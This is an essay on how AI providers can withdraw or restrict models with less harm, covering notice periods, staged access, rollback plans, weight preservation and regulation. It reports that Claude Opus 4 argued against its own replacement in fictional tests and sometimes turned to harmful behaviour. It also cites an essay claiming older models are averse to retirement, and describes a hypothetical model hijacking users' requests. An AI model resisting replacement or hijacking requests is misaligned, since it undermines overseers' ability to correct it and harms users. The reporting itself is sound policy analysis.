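Most ways to make a withdrawal less harmful are up to the provider, which can give people more time, restrict the model before shutting it down, or keep it running for the few who need it most. Customers can also prepare a fallback. All of these measures have drawbacks.

### How long to wait

Suppose a provider announces a withdrawal today and shuts the model down T days later. The total harm over that period is

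H(T) = d × T + L(T)

Here d is the harm the model does each day, and L(T), the transition loss, is everything users lose because of the change. L(T) shrinks as T grows because people have longer to prepare.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the transition loss is 1,000 units if users get no notice. Of these, 200 are unavoidable and the other 800 halve with every 30 days of notice, so the loss with T days of notice is L(T) = 200 + 800 × 2^(−T/30). Suppose also that a mildly flawed model does 2 units of harm a day and a dangerous one does 50.

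| Notice | Transition loss | Total harm, mildly flawed model | Total harm, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 days | 600 | 660 | 2,100 |
| 90 days | 300 | 480 | 4,800 |
| 180 days | 213 | 573 | 9,213 |
| 365 days | 200 | 930 | 18,450 |

The best notice period is about 96 days for the mildly flawed model and zero for the dangerous one. The first day of notice spares users about 18 units of harm and later days spare them less, so any model that does more than about 18 units of harm a day should be withdrawn without notice.

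The provider often has to act before it knows d. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of doing 300 units of harm a day, and otherwise does 2, the expected harm is about 32 units a day. That is enough to justify an immediate shutdown, even though the model will usually turn out to be fairly harmless. A suspension suits this situation better than a retirement because the provider can reverse it.

The formula also adds up harms that fall on different people. A month's notice may help users who are in no danger from the model, but during that month the model may injure someone who has never used it.

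### Getting people to use the notice

Longer notice is expensive for the provider and achieves little if nobody acts on it. Developers with six months' notice moved late almost as often as those with two months', so better warnings may help more than extra time.

Besides emailing whoever opened the account, a provider could attach the shutdown date to every answer from a deprecated model. The customer's software, which receives those answers, could then alert its programmers automatically. This would cost very little, but it would not help if the software reads only the text of the answer, as many older programs probably do.

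Anthropic lets customers download a file that breaks down their use by model and by API key, the code that identifies an account or program to the provider. A company with forty internal tools, each with its own key, can use the file to find the three that still call the old model. This helps only if someone at the company already knows that the model is being retired.

Short test shutdowns are harder to ignore than a written notice. The provider could switch the old model off for ten minutes at an announced time a month before the final shutdown, then for an hour a week later. Programs that can't run without the old model would fail while the provider could still turn it back on. But each test is a real outage. A clinic could lose its check on prescriptions for an hour, so the provider would have to exempt such customers or agree on a time with them. The tests would also probably miss a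 program that runs once a month.

A test shutdown makes no sense for an AI companion, since it would upset people without giving them anything to fix. Customers who use a model in their software can run their own test without waiting for the provider. They can block the model in their systems for an hour and see what happens.

### Closing a model in stages

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, starting with new customers, much as British regulators phased out co-proxamol. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never used the service. On July 2, it also excluded organizations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can keep using the service until January 2027, eight months after the announcement. However, the 60-day rule could exclude a company that relies on its model only for a quarterly report.

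Staged access is even more useful when a model is dangerous. In the earlier example, the model does 50 units of harm a day. Suppose 48 of them come from public accounts and 2 from a group of clinics. The clinics would lose 700 units if their access ended today, but only 100 if it ended after 14 days, when they would have a fallback ready. The public would lose 300 units either way.

| Decision | Harm from the model | Transition loss | Total |
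|---|---|---|---|
| Shut everyone out today | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shut everyone out in 14 days | 700 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Shut the public out today and the clinics in 14 days | 28 | 400 | 428 |

The mixed approach does less than half as much harm as either of the others. It requires the provider to know which accounts belong to clinics, and most providers would have to collect that information in advance. Natalizumab returned to the market on similar terms, for patients whose doctors could show that the patients needed it.

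### Planned rollback since 2023

An early plan for withdrawing a model in an emergency came from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. They argued that testing before release will always miss some dangers, so providers need practised ways to restrict a model afterwards. They described five kinds of restriction, most of which companies have since used in some form:

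- Restrictions on users either block certain people or keep access only for an approved list. Mythos 5 came back to selected partners this way in June 2026.
- Limits on frequency cap how much anyone can use the model, as Character.AI did with its two-hour limit for teenagers.
- Limits on features remove one ability and leave the rest. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 is an example.
- Limits on use forbid applications in which the model's failure or removal could do serious harm.
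- Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

Much of the plan is preparation. The provider decides in advance what evidence will trigger each restriction and who can order it. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at night. The head of the security team shuts it down without waking the chief executive, because the written plan gives them that authority. Keeping such a team on duty around the clock is expensive, and if the triggers are too sensitive, the team will withdraw models unnecessarily.

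O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers warn customers in order of risk, starting with safety-critical services such as mental-health apps. They also suggest writing exceptions into contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime. Otherwise, a provider could face pressure to bring back a dangerous model to avoid paying compensation.

In another of their scenarios, attackers find a way around a model's safeguards. The company considers keeping access for an approved list of trusted customers, but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. In the clinic example above, the exception is worth making only while harm through the clinics' accounts stays below about 43 units a day, and a successful break-in could push it above that.

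*Deployment corrections* treats a shutdown as one end of a scale, and a 2024 follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, places that scale within a wider system of overlapping defences. The June 2026 suspension began at the shutdown end, with everyone losing both models, and the approved list came two weeks later. A list of vetted organizations prepared in advance might have helped some Mythos 5 customers, if the government had accepted it.

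### Exports and tested fallbacks

Exporting data lets people keep what they made with a model after it is gone. Someone with an AI companion can keep the conversations and the description of the character. A company can keep its prompts, its test questions and the old model's answers to them, which it needs to judge a replacement.

A read-only period before a shutdown makes it easier for users to export their data, because nothing changes while they copy it. OpenAI scheduled one for Evals, its platform for testing models on a customer's own tasks. Existing tests were to become read-only on October 31, 2026, and the platform was to close on November 30. The timing was awkward for customers who used Evals to check replacements for the models that OpenAI shut down on October 23, because they had to move their tests as well.

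Letting users export their chats costs the provider little, but a file of intimate conversations can leak from a user's laptop. Another model given the same file also won't necessarily sound like the old one.

A fallback protects people for whom even a short gap in service is dangerous. *Deployment corrections* lists an older model, ordinary software and human operators as options, and recommends that contracts require a fallback for safety-critical uses. O'Brien and colleagues concede that customers may ignore this requirement or build a backup that doesn't work. They add that in some areas, such as decisions about nuclear weapons, limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

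Organizations can only know that a fallback works by using it. A hospital could run its manual check for a day every few months, which takes staff time but keeps their skills from fading. Companies that rely on a second provider should choose one that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Forrester's *Total Recall* warned after the June suspension that relying on a single advanced model had become a risk to business continuity. It also called the instinct to switch to a non-American provider wrong, because European and Chinese models carry their own export-control risks. By that reasoning, using two providers in different countries is safer than relying on either one alone.

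### Keeping or releasing the weights

Storing a model's weights costs little and makes it possible to bring the model back later. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least the lifetime of the company. When it deprecates a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences, without promising to act on them.

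Anthropic also hopes that gentler retirements will make models less likely to act harmfully to avoid being replaced. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and sometimes turned to harmful behaviour when it had no acceptable way to prevent it. Anthropic also thinks retirement might matter morally to the models, though it considers this speculative. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its own retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published its help page for those users.

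Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. In late February, it announced that the model would remain available to all paying users of its chat product, and that others could apply for API access, which it said it would grant liberally. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, because the model's interview answers included a request for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections". Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models.

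The Decoder reported critics' concern that such gestures make it hard to tell philosophical caution from marketing. By contrast, *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026), an essay written for the research group Anima Labs, argues that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that companies disrespect them by retiring them anyway. Newer models object less, which Fiora Starlight suspects is a sign of damage. It is hard to know how much weight to give a model's statements about itself, and Anthropic acknowledges that the context of an interview can bias the answers.

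Continued access to Opus 3 helps users far more than stored weights do. A promise to preserve a model that lasts only as long as the company does would end in a bankruptcy, when users of a small companion app would need it most. An independent trustee could hold a copy and release it if the company closed, though somebody would still have to pay for the servers.

Releasing the weights would free users from depending on the provider, as the release of Parse's server software did, but nobody could undo the release. For that reason, O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their plan. Release is a reasonable last step when the maker of a harmless companion model is closing, but it would be a terrible choice for a model withdrawn because it was dangerous.

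### What the rules say

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, so the model can be fixed without being withdrawn.

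The dialogue is optional, so the Commission can move faster in an emergency. A recital of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives providers procedural rights as a safeguard. Article 93 itself doesn't require comparable safeguards for the model's users, such as notice, an export period or a check on whether a hospital has a fallback.

EU rules require some customers to plan for losing a technology service. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires them to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions, and these strategies must allow for the supplier's failure. According to *What you need to build for your DORA Article 28 exit strategy*, by the software company Codekeeper, the plans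 must be comprehensive, documented, sufficiently tested and periodically reviewed. Codekeeper stresses that an untested plan does not serve its purpose.

A bank that uses a hosted model to screen payments for fraud would probably need such a plan. The plan might name a second model, require the bank to keep its old rule-based filter working, and set out how many staff would have to check payments by hand. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) describes a July 2026 statement in which European financial supervisors asked firms to manage the risks of the most advanced AI models. The statement places no new legal duties on AI providers, but Goodwin, a law firm, expects banks to ask them how their models fail and what happens when service stops. DORA already requires contracts to cover business continuity, data transfer and the right to terminate.

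An exit plan doesn't give a bank any right to use the model. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* reported in May 2026 that the European Central Bank was pressing banks about the security risks from models like Mythos while talks on giving those banks access to Mythos had stalled.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. It would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down promptly, and to state in writing the conditions for doing so, before they trained it. The requirement would have applied at first to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations.

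The bill added that a developer carrying out a full shutdown must "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The clause was unusual in acknowledging that a shutdown can itself be dangerous. But it didn't say how much disruption would justify a delay, and a developer often can't tell whether a customer's software helps run something like a power station. Requiring infrastructure operators to tell their provider what they use a model for would have made the clause much easier to comply with.

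After the June suspension, Anthropic proposed a fair and transparent federal legal process for blocking unsafe releases. Such a process would give companies a better chance to contest weak evidence. To protect customers as well, it would need a way to exempt safety-critical users for a few days when that is safe enough.

### Does dependence make unsafe models too costly to withdraw?

O'Brien and colleagues feared in 2023 that companies would find it harder to withdraw a model once many people depended on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other companies had built much on either. As more people use a model, and for more sensitive work, customers and shareholders have stronger reasons to resist a shutdown, and even regulators may hesitate. A company that withdraws its model also loses business to competitors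 that keep similar models running.

Later events partly support this worry. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days when users protested, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove a model it called a security risk. The quick withdrawal of Fable 5 is only weak evidence against the worry. Forrester thought the suspension was unlikely to have done companies much harm, since most had not yet built the model into their products, and warned that the next suspension might come later in a model's life.

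OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite a larger protest than the first. Few developers leave a provider over a retirement, so companies may lose less business than they fear. Most users also have a decent substitute. It would be harder to withdraw a model that hospitals or power companies have used for two years, and no government or provider has yet had to do that in a hurry.

Under the formula, if deeper dependence doubles the avoidable part of the loss from 800 to 1,600 units, immediate shutdown is the best choice only if the model causes at least about 37 units of harm a day, up from 18. A model that causes 30 units a day should now be withdrawn with some notice, although it is no safer than before. Dependence can therefore be a good reason to delay a shutdown, which is why letting it build up without fallbacks is dangerous.

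Most remedies have to be in place well before a model is withdrawn. Providers can keep a new model out of high-stakes uses until customers have tested a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest a shared insurance fund, like those shipowners run, to cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The fund would need strict rules, or a careless company could release risky models and let the others pay.

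### Do users have a claim to continued access?

*The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, asks Google to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro online and cites a submission by the #keep4o movement to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. It calls OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o a "bait-and-switch", saying the company encouraged people to build their lives around the model and then took it away. It argues that disabled, neurodivergent and older users lose the most and have the least say. A reply directed the writer to Google's feedback form.

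The post's most persuasive argument is that when a company sells companionship or says that access will continue, it gives people a reason to rely on it and should bear some of the burden if it withdraws the model. Its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro has no substitute is less convincing, because it doesn't compare the model with others.

Providers say they can't afford to run every model forever, and capacity used for an old model can't serve the much larger number of people using new ones. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* questioned Anthropic's argument about cost, pointing out that OpenAI had about a hundred models in its API. By keeping Opus 3 available, Anthropic has shown that it can afford to keep one popular model, but not that it could afford to keep them all.

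Cost is also a weak objection to keeping a model available if the users who want it are willing to pay for it. OpenAI could in principle offer groups of individuals the same dedicated capacity it offers some businesses, though free users would still lose access.

No claim of this kind can cover a model that is seriously endangering other people. The question is harder when the danger is mainly to the users themselves, as many of the lawsuits over GPT-4o allege. Adults may accept risks to themselves, but a person in the middle of a delusion is badly placed to judge whether the model is reinforcing it.

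A right to permanent access would be too strong. Users have a much better claim to a firm end date, a copy of their data and enough time to use it. Banks can already negotiate terms like these, but someone with a $20 subscription has to accept whatever the provider offers.
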